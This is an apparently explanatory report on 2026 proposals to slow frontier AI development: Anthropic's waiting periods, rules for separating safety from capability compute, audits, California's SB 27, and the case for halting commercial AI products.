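Anthropic's waiting period and OpenAI's limits partly resemble the safety-only proposal. The waiting period restricts only research aimed at improving capabilities, so safety researchers could use a new model immediately. OpenAI's limits make further progress depend on progress in safety. Neither company has proposed ending capability research now or withdrawing its products.

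### Critics who want the companies to stop

Olle Häggström, who writes the newsletter Crunch Time for Humanity, compares the companies to drivers speeding through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks they need to stop, and that Amodei is offering only to drive very slightly slower. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day waiting periods would gain a total of 6 × 14 = 84 days if people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude and nothing at all advances during each wait.

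On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to a delay of 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Most of the possible benefit would therefore come from the longer wait, which Anthropic has not adopted on its own. Both totals are high estimates, because research with older models would continue during the wait. Lifland, who modelled the 14-day period, estimates a delay of only weeks.

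Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. His view is one side of a debate about "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander, who in 2022 had opposed turning against the AI companies, argued against SURA. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in favour of it.

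A company that stops alone gives up the lead, and its rivals may continue, so the direct delay to AI development could be small. Supporters of SURA also hope to raise awareness, since governments might take the danger more seriously if a leading developer gave up its own business because of it. This benefit is hard to estimate, and the company could get it only once.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind Anthropic's position. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by adopting a good safety practice that attracts job candidates, which pushes rivals to copy it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He believes Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", and if they are, the strategy's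 benefits don't justify the acceleration. Amodei also concedes that the strategy still works from second place, though less well, which weakens the safety argument for staying in front.

The AI Futures Project is friendlier to the essay. Lifland calls it a step in the right direction and supports the first three of Amodei's principles. But the group expects safety research to take many years, and the American lead over China is too short for a slowdown within the US to last that long. The group therefore favours an immediate pause partly to show China that the US is serious, with negotiations for an international slowdown to follow. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Even this plan is less strict than the safety-only proposal, because it allows capability research to restart before researchers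 have solved the safety problems.

### Are the calls self-serving?

Other critics distrust the companies' motives. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the conservative outlet The Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. Goertzel, a longtime researcher on artificial general intelligence, calls the proposed slowdown "precalculatedly abortive", which suggests that its author expected it to fail. Terry's National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

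One version of this charge is that the rules would shut out competitors. Audits and embedded evaluators cost money, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. A coordinated slowdown could also preserve the existing ranking of companies. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing as one that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken.

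However, some of the rules would hurt the leaders most. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would delay the company with the best model most, and a company further behind may never have to wait. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' legal liability for harm. Neither position obviously protects a dominant company. Altman's decision not to wait for an antitrust waiver is also evidence against the idea that the companies mainly want permission to form a cartel.

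The charge that the companies expect their calls to fail is harder to answer. If the government never acts, a company can take credit for asking and keep racing. Anthropic's 14-day wait, compared with the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone, is consistent with this suspicion. It is also consistent with the explanation that Anthropic would lose its position if it waited longer while its rivals continued. The timing looks convenient too, since the second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which suggests at least that investors did not expect the new commitments to be expensive.

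A rule can be good even if the company proposing it benefits, so the company's motives matter most when the public has to take its promises on trust. This is a strong reason to want evaluators with employee-like access. They could check whether Anthropic keeps each new model out of capability research for 14 days, and whether it uses the delay before January for the security and alignment work that Amodei described.

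## Autumn 2026: rules that separate safety work from capability work

Evaluators can check that Anthropic keeps a new model out of capability research only if someone has defined capability research. Several people tried to define it in the autumn of 2026, all by sorting compute. Anthropic had given a reason for this approach in September, when it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Auditors can count chips and check the records of the jobs that run on them, but they can't audit what a researcher is thinking about.

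### Six percent of one week's research compute

Anthropic applied the idea to itself first. Based on its chip use from 13 to 20 July 2026, it estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The share is almost the same at Larsen and Dean's invented company, where research with little effect on capability takes 4 of every 68 units of research compute, or 5.9 percent.

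One week is a short sample, so a temporary change in compute use can distort it. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, including 6 for safety and 40 for a large training run. When the run ends, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent until the company finds another use for those chips, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

The figure also depends on what a company counts as safety work. If a tenth of the other 94 units went to training with human feedback, a company that counted such training as alignment work could report about 15 percent for the same week. Figures from two companies are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same definition.

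IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research's share of compute does not directly show how much effort the company puts into it, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. The caveat is fair, since Chen and colleagues' automated alignment experiments needed very little compute. But OpenAI's superalignment team was short of chips, so some safety projects would use much more compute if they could get it.

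The 6 percent figure is a poor measure of how fast capability research is going. A company could double its safety share to 12 percent and still have 88 percent of its research compute for everything else. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing, and plans to have its embedded evaluators check them.

### What counts as capability work

Leicht wrote in November that the problem with pacing is that no one knows what it means in practice. A day earlier, Westover and Sheffield had published a definition of "capabilities activities" for use in laws or voluntary commitments. Larsen and Dean's proposal appeared at the same time, with a supplement on the same question. Larsen commented on drafts of the definition, so the two efforts are not independent.

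Westover and Sheffield wanted a definition with three properties. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still do this when companies rearrange or relabel their work to avoid it. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

Counting everything an AI company does as capability work is a very simple definition that has all three properties. Westover and Sheffield start from this definition but make exceptions, because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The exceptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If officials find these hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest removing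 one or both exceptions, so that the work counts as capability work.

Larsen and Dean's central examples of capability work are:

- experiments to improve algorithms or training data
- generating or filtering that data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company to help with any of these

They admit that a precise definition is hard to give. They care little about the exact wording as long as a company can't use its exempt research compute in ways that raise capability a lot.

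This is also why they count mixed work as capability work. If a safety purpose were enough for an exemption, a company could exempt much of its most valuable research without lying. Such a rule would have exempted InstructGPT, for example.

Westover and Sheffield think the boundary of capability work is too fuzzy for their definition to match it exactly, so they choose which mistakes to risk. Suppose a company may use 20 units of compute for capability work. If officials wrongly exempt another 5 units, the company can do a quarter more capability research than the law intended, and its rivals will ask for the same treatment. If officials wrongly count 5 units of harmless work as capability work, the company must fit it within the 20, and AI progress is no faster.

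The second mistake makes safety research compete for scarce compute with work that improves the next product, because both count toward the limit. A company under commercial pressure will probably cut the safety project first. Scalable oversight research is especially at risk because it can also produce better training data. The strict rule may therefore be right for slowing AI down but still reduce some of the research that the delay is supposed to make time for.

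Small uses of compute hardly affect the total, so Westover and Sheffield don't much mind how officials classify them. This saves a lot of argument. Here is how the rules would probably sort four projects:

| Project | Effect on capability | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a better mix of training data for the next model | Direct | Capability work |
| Train an assistant with human feedback to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | Makes the model more useful as well as safer | Capability work, because it is mixed |
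| Test whether a finished model deceives its users | Little, if nobody uses the results in training | Exempt |
| Find out how a very small model recalls earlier text | Possible later, if someone builds on the finding | Too small to affect the total |

The third project could change category even if the test stayed the same. A company can use the same questions to check whether a model is safe to release, or use them to train the next model to score better. An auditor would need to know how the company used the results.

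The fourth project resembles the interpretability research that led to H3, the design that nearly matched the transformer with less computation. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also took little compute. A limit on compute is a poor way to stop ideas like these, but it is better at slowing their use, because a company has to test a new idea at scale and then train a large model to get the full benefit.

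### Logging, classifying, publishing and auditing

Larsen and Dean's system for checking a company's use of compute has four steps. In the first, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who ran the job, when, on what kind of chip, and for how many chip-hours. For a research job, the entry also includes the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer traffic, it includes the model and whether the conversation later feeds into training. That last field would help an auditor with cases like the third project above.

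In the second step, the company converts the different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because chips are spare, broken or newly installed.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with their invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capability work:

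| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and training | 64 | 19 |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows both count as capability work, so its total share of compute falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the compute taken from capability work goes to customers, but research with little effect on capability still rises from 6 to 37 percent of all research compute. Gan notes that Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The example company would meet that target in compute after the change if all its exempt research were safety research.

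In the third step, the company publishes its figures, perhaps every two weeks. Each report explains the method, estimates the error rate and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 exempt projects, chosen at random, with large projects more likely to appear. If 10 percent of the supposedly exempt compute were going to capability work, a report would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one capability project. At 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and about 95 percent across five. These chances assume that a reader would recognise capability work from the description.

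Larsen and Dean want companies to make these disclosures where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They think a chief executive who could be liable for a wrong figure would want thorough internal checks. Executives might still mislead the public, and employees might hide things from executives.

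The fourth step is an outside audit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides it into two jobs. The auditor must confirm that the company used the visible chips as it claims and that it has no other chips doing prohibited work. Almost any restriction requires the second job. A waiting period, for example, is useless if the company can run its newest model on unmonitored chips.

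Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, when an hour of capability compute would be worth much more to a company than it is today. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability work might actually be using 26 percent. That would seriously breach the limit, but it would still be far below the 66 percent the company started with.

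No company has yet gone through such an audit, but Anthropic has let outsiders examine a related question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to say when a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations quite uncertain.

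Compute should be easier to audit than the effect of AI on research, because chip-hours are more definite and less useful to a competitor. But descriptions of the 30 projects that are detailed enough to show little effect on capability may also reveal the ideas behind the projects. The public would then have to trust an auditor that couldn't report everything it had seen.

Even so, the system would supply most of what OpenAI's 20 percent promise lacked. Disclosure alone does not slow anyone down, but Larsen and Dean hope it would let a company prove it was slowing down, so that others could follow without relying on its word.

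### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a way to avoid most of the sorting of research into safety and capability work. A company would have to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 25 percent, for "transparent" safety research. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results, with limited exceptions, but would not judge whether the research was really about safety. The group also suggested a minimum of 70 percent for customers, which would leave at most 5 percent for secret research of any kind.

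The AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage capability work, because a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can read about. Publication would also let outsiders spot the worst violations. The group proposes that the government measure AI capabilities directly and adjust the minimum shares if progress is too fast or too slow.

The rule avoids arguments about classification and reduces the reward for capability research, but it could also spread capability gains that researchers make by accident. The engineers who designed H3 had read published interpretability research. Under this rule, a company would publish such findings along with the code, and developers in countries with no restrictions could use them. MIRI chose secrecy in 2018 to prevent this.

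It doesn't avoid classification completely either. Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a reliable method of getting weapons instructions out of a model. The exceptions would have to cover such research, and somebody would have to decide which requests for secrecy were genuine, though that is still far less work than sorting every job in the company.

Another way to avoid sorting research into safety and capability work is to limit its results, as Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss would. Kaplan notes that developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. By November, however, Lifland was most enthusiastic about a cap on research compute, which does require sorting research.

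### Where the extra safety compute should come from

A minimum for safety research doesn't specify which other uses must give up chips. Gan, an economist, models a company that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats the top experts. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way, but does not offer this as a forecast.

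Taking the extra safety compute from customers reduces their service and doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. This also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed up when capability research is finished.

In the main scenario, taking compute from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested, which could also cut capability research, lowered it by less than one further percentage point. Whether this result counts against a cap on research compute depends on how compute is divided at the start. Capability research becomes the better source of compute when its share is above about 64 percent. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses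 other than serving paying customers.

Gan's regulator also refuses to delay any capability by more than 12 months or to reduce customers' service by more than a fixed amount. The model therefore doesn't show that slowing capability research is not worthwhile for people who would accept a delay of many years. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety research also advances capability.

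### How much delay a cap or a waiting period would buy

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year. Estimates for a 60-to-90-day waiting period are lower, at about two to five months depending on the milestone. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would delay it by 37 days.

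It may seem odd that cutting capability compute by three quarters would gain only a year. Gan's model helps to explain this, although Gan did not design it for the purpose. It assumes that

research speed ∝ √(share of compute × total compute)

so halving the share leaves 71 percent of the speed. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent leaves about 48 percent. But Gan also assumes that the company's total compute doubles every six months. After about 13 months, 15 percent of the larger total is as much compute as 66 percent was at the start. Progress that would have taken 18 months therefore takes about 27, a delay of nine months. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the result depends heavily on how much research needs compute. With a fourth root in the formula instead of a square root, the delay is only about six months.

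Any cap set at a fixed percentage weakens as compute grows. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips as well.

Under a waiting period, by contrast, the company keeps all its research compute and loses only the use of its newest model. A wait of 60 days can cause a delay of 126 days because the wait applies again to each generation, and each model takes longer to develop with weaker tools. The delay is no larger because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind. Their 126-day delay is about a third of the 360 days in Häggström's calculation, where research stopped during each wait.

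Longer waits seem somewhat less efficient. A 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait gains 2.1. Amodei hoped that pacing might give alignment research an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period he has proposed would not gain that much time.

The estimates are not fully independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Larsen and Dean wrote for the same group. The estimates for waiting periods also depend on how much better the newest model is at research than the one before it. A waiting period does almost nothing if the difference is small, but it could have a larger effect than any of these estimates if new models suddenly become much better at research.

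elifland and romeo also distinguish a waiting period from a freeze, under which models above a fixed level of capability may never do capability research. A waiting period lets the research models improve, but always some months late. A freeze holds them where they are. Either rule can apply only inside the company or to customers as well. The version that covers only the company is kinder to customers, but someone then has to make sure that customers are not doing the company's research for it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued for restricting internal use in preference to moving compute. elifland and romeo would push for whichever is more feasible.

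Both approaches differ from delaying training runs. If a company postpones a run but its researchers keep finding better algorithms, unused ideas accumulate, as they can during a halt. Lifland adds that another country could steal these ideas in the meantime. A cap reduces this problem because it slows research as well as training.

### California's SB 27

Leicht warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version of pacing if nobody worked out a good one first. About three weeks later, in December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would impose a research compute cap and a waiting period, both from 1 April 2027. As introduced, it leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait.

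Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Their praise is expected because they had already proposed both measures, so their long list of criticisms is more informative.

The bill covers a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year, including compute and staff pay. Such a company could use no more than the set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

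The waiting period starts when the developer last changes a frontier model's weights, so further training restarts it. During this period, the developer may train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier AI.

For a few weeks or months, then, safety researchers could use the newest model but capability researchers could not. This is the measure in the bill closest to the safety-only proposal, although it applies to one model at a time and the company can keep selling that model. It also brings back the problem of mixed work, because an agent doing safety research with the new model, such as improving scalable oversight, may also find a better way to train the next one. Lifland and colleagues think the bill's definition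 of the waiting period is good but somewhat vague, and that it may need more detail before anyone can enforce it.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also set a minimum share of compute for safety, or limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. The office would then need its own definition of safety research. Companies would have an incentive to stretch it, because calling a project safety research would help them meet the minimum. The exception to the waiting period creates the same incentive. A strict rule about mixed work, like Larsen and Dean's, would help in both cases.

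Lifland and colleagues' first major concern is that neither the cap nor the waiting period covers models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less, about half of what GPT-4 took. A company could do its research with a new model just under that threshold. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving so fast that such a model could already outperform larger, older models that had cleared a waiting period of several months.

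This depends on how fast algorithms improve. At the rate that MIRI's researchers cited in 2025, a threefold saving in compute each year, a new model at the threshold would need about two years of progress to match one trained with ten times as much compute, so a wait of a few months would be far too short. Lifland and colleagues' worry is therefore convincing only if progress has become much faster since then, as they believe, or if the older models were not much above the threshold. Either way, the exemption becomes a weaker safeguard every year, because the same amount of compute can train a more capable model. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

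The spending test has a similar weakness. Only research on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a company that shifted enough work to smaller models might escape the cap entirely. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model right away, without adding to that developer's share. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer.

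The bill counts compute in operations, while Larsen and Dean would use chip-hours converted to a common unit. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure operations. Chips differ a good deal, so a developer with many kinds has more room to choose a method that makes its research share look small. Two companies doing the same amount of capability research could report different shares, which is unfair to the one with fewer kinds of chip.

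The larger developers would have to publish "frontier visibility reports" covering their models' capabilities, their use of compute, and employee surveys, including on how much AI speeds up their work. These resemble Larsen and Dean's disclosures, but independent verification would not begin until 1 October 2028. For the first 18 months, the cap would depend on the companies' own figures, which the regulator would have no power to audit. Those 18 months are longer than the year of delay that Lifland and colleagues call a quite optimistic hope for the bill.

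A company that broke the law could face a court order and a fine for each violation. The maximum fine is $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, and that percentage is blank too. At $1 million a day, a year of fines would total $365 million, little more than a third of the research spending that brings a company under the law. Unless the legislature chooses a substantial percentage, a developer might decide that breaking the cap was worth the money. Only the state's attorney general could bring a case, and there are no criminal penalties.

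The other major concern is that the bill will take effect too late to do enough. An April start would be very fast for legislation, but the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by May 2027. His colleagues on the analysis expect one later that year. If they are right, California would have only a few months to enforce the new limits before companies had AI systems that were better at research than their employees.

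## 2026: whether commercial use should stop as well

SB 27 and most other rules drafted in 2026 would slow research but let companies keep selling their models. The safety-only proposal would stop the sales too. Many people who want to halt large training runs would still allow existing products, as would the draft treaty by MIRI researchers, so stopping commercial use needs a separate argument.

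### Three kinds of commercial halt

| Version | What would end | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|
| All AI products | Everything from spam filters to chatbots | Software without AI |
| Products built on frontier models | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, and other companies' software that runs on the same models | Narrow systems, and small or old models |
| Freeze at today's capability | The release of better models | Every existing product |

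Ending all AI products would also stop a lot of software that has little to do with the danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google and Meta, which also build frontier models, had some of the rest, but other companies owned much of it.

Ending only frontier products fits the safety-only proposal better, but it would affect developers unequally. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could keep paying for research, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on selling their models.

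In November 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies in California, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). They want a judge to freeze the development and deployment of new models until the companies can address potentially catastrophic risks. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) adds public accountability as a condition, so better safety methods alone might not end the freeze. More than 60 organisations and experts have also called for a "global moratorium on frontier AI", in the words of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. This could mean either a freeze on new models or an end to frontier products.

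### The case for stopping sales

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wants customers to stop using generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that developers are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent. Marcus says the developers are already causing harm, and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for the risks. He does not worry much about extinction, so people can accept his argument without accepting the extinction risk that the safety-only proposal usually assumes.

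A boycott needs no new law, but a small boycott might achieve nothing. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. If that is still true, the company could sell the compute boycotters stop using to other customers and lose no revenue.

The main economic argument for stopping commercial use is that revenue from current customers funds the development of new models. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so sales covered nearly all of them. By Gan's reading of the company's accounts, at most 38 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use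 and free users.

Investors who expect future sales also pay for growth. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. Few would invest that much if they expected a permanent ban on the product.

Competition for customers also pushes companies to develop AI faster. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Models get cheaper as they age. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so a company that stopped improving its models would probably have to keep lowering its prices. A ban on sales would remove this pressure, though governments might still want the most capable AI for military reasons.

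Customers supply training data too. In Larsen and Dean's example, about a tenth of customer traffic feeds back into training, either directly or after paraphrasing. This is a weak reason for ending sales, because a government could forbid companies to train on conversations. It is harder to stop rivals from improving their own models by training them on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The AI Futures Project expects slower American progress to slow Chinese companies, partly because they would have weaker models to distill from. Withdrawing a model from sale would make distillation much harder.

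The argument from present-day harm is the only one that would still apply if models never improved again. A freeze on capability work would not address this harm, since the products would stay on sale. Withdrawing them would help with harm done through a company's own service, but people could still misuse models they had already downloaded, and nobody would be monitoring that use.

If capability research continued, a ban on sales could speed it up. In Larsen and Dean's example, the chips that had served customers could go to research, raising the share used for capability work from 66 to 85 percent. By Gan's square-root formula, research would then go about 13 percent faster. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of expenses without sales at the third-quarter rate. A ban on sales is therefore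 useful mainly when combined with a ban on capability research, as in the safety-only proposal.

### Making developers serve customers instead

The AI Futures Project would slow research by reserving 70 percent of a company's compute for customers or, in its simplest pause, all of it. A developer has a limited number of chips, and those serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

An auditor would mostly have to check that the chips were serving outsiders, which is easier than judging the purpose of a research project. The group thinks the US government could already pace American companies with almost no further preparation. IFP favours a similar shift partly because it would spread the use of existing AI faster.

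Counting customer use as harmless has two problems. First, some customers are AI developers, who can use a model for their own capability research. The rule would take compute from one company's researchers and might give some of it to another's. A company could also arrange for outsiders to do its capability research, and Larsen and Dean list the use of external compute among the evasions that can happen without explicit deception. Second, misuse is likely to grow with traffic, and so is the compute needed for safeguard classifiers.

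Customers would also have to want all this extra service. If 70 percent of Anthropic's compute went to paying customers, they would get about 2.6 times as much as in the first half of 2026. The company could probably sell some of the extra at current prices, because it has had more demand than it could meet, but it might have to cut prices to sell the rest.

The increase in revenue depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, meaning a 1 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.1, selling 2.6 times as much would bring in only 9 percent more revenue. If customers would buy it all at the current price, revenue would be 2.6 times as high. The true figure is probably between the two, and the elasticity estimates cover only the short run.

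### Would the extra revenue pay for faster research later?

A company could spend the extra revenue on chips. The minimum shares for customers and published safety research would leave at most 5 percent of its compute for secret research, compared with 66 percent for capability work in Larsen and Dean's example. The company's total compute would have to become 13 times as large to offset the rule's effect, and even 2.6 times the revenue is very unlikely to achieve that. The bigger concern is that all those chips would become available for research when the rule ends.

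Gan's formula gives a rough idea of the effect, again with compute doubling every six months and AI taking 18 months at full speed to beat the top experts. Suppose that the rule starts at the beginning of this period and cuts capability research from 66 to 5 percent of compute. Any extra revenue increases the company's stock of chips in the same proportion from the second year. AI would then beat the top experts after this many months:

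| How long the rule lasts | No extra revenue | 9 percent more revenue | 2.6 times the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| No end date | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The rule's time limit matters more than revenue. The one-year rule gains only about four months, because compute has quadrupled by the time it ends. A very large rise in revenue would remove most of that gain. Without an end date, the rule gains about 17 months, or about a year if revenue rises that much.

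The calculation is crude because it assumes that published safety research adds nothing to capability and that chip makers could supply whatever a richer company ordered. It also leaves out the government's power to raise the minimum shares.

Ending sales would reduce the money for new chips, but only gradually, because developers order chips years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is about three times its annualized spending on compute in the spring, and its reserves could cover that amount without any sales. A one-year sales ban might therefore do little to slow the build-up of chips unless companies cancelled their orders. The safety-only proposal might last many years,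 however, and a ban that long could slow the build-up considerably.

### What a halt would cost

Ending frontier products would affect more than a billion people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people presumably use both, so the figures can't be added.

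Anthropic's revenue, about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, gives a rough lower limit on what its service is worth to paying customers. The figure leaves out free users and every other developer, but it doesn't subtract any harm the products do to other people.

Ending sales would hurt suppliers too. Anthropic's purchase commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so the company is counting on a lot of growth. Without sales, it could not meet most of these commitments, and data centre owners would have to find other tenants for buildings full of AI chips. A freeze would be easier on suppliers at first, since current revenue nearly covers the $70 billion due in the coming year, but later payments would be a problem if sales stopped growing.

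Stopping commercial use would prevent some scientific work but not all of it. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which required access to a product. But Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind had used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, and a ban on sales would not have prevented that.

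Many of the hoped-for benefits in medicine also depend mainly on continued capability research. IFP lists new cures among the things that more advanced AI could bring. Taking today's models off the market would deprive patients only of the benefits those models already provide.

A commercial halt would also hinder safety research, because independent researchers often study models through the same services as everyone else. Unless the halt made an exception for them, only the developers' own staff could keep looking for faults.

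### Who would pay for safety research?

Safety research is cheap by the standards of frontier developers. By Gan's account, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If safety work took 6 percent of the spending that did not serve paying customers, in line with Anthropic's estimate for July, it cost about $240 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year, excluding salaries.

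Anthropic's reserves could pay for this for more than a century if the company owed nothing to anyone else. But its suppliers would want their money, so a government that ended sales would have to protect the safety budget from them or take it over. Bengio and others want a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That larger programme would cost more than $5 billion a year if the same share were applied to the same part of Anthropic's compute spending.

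Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. A tax of about 1.5 percent on the $70 billion that Anthropic is due to spend in the coming year would raise roughly $1 billion, enough to replace its present safety compute. However, the tax would raise much less if companies stopped selling AI and cancelled their chip orders. It therefore suits a slowdown that keeps products on sale better than a commercial halt, after which the money would probably have to come from general taxation.

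Philanthropy has a similar weakness. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. This is about twice the annual cost of its safety compute, although employees may give to causes other than safety. If the company makes its matching gifts in shares, as the non-cash charges suggest, a ban on its products would destroy most of the gifts' value.

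A halt would at least make compute cheaper. If companies could not use their chips for products or capability research, the chips would lose most of their value, and a public safety programme might be able to rent them for little more than their running costs.

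## 2026: how governments have responded

Only a government can make every company in a country stop capability research, and by early December 2026 no leading AI country had tried to do so. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the president opposed a slowdown, while two members of Congress proposed banning the most capable systems.

### The White House

Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Donald Trump rejected the idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the US was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He acknowledged that the government could add guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. The Associated Press reported the same day that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

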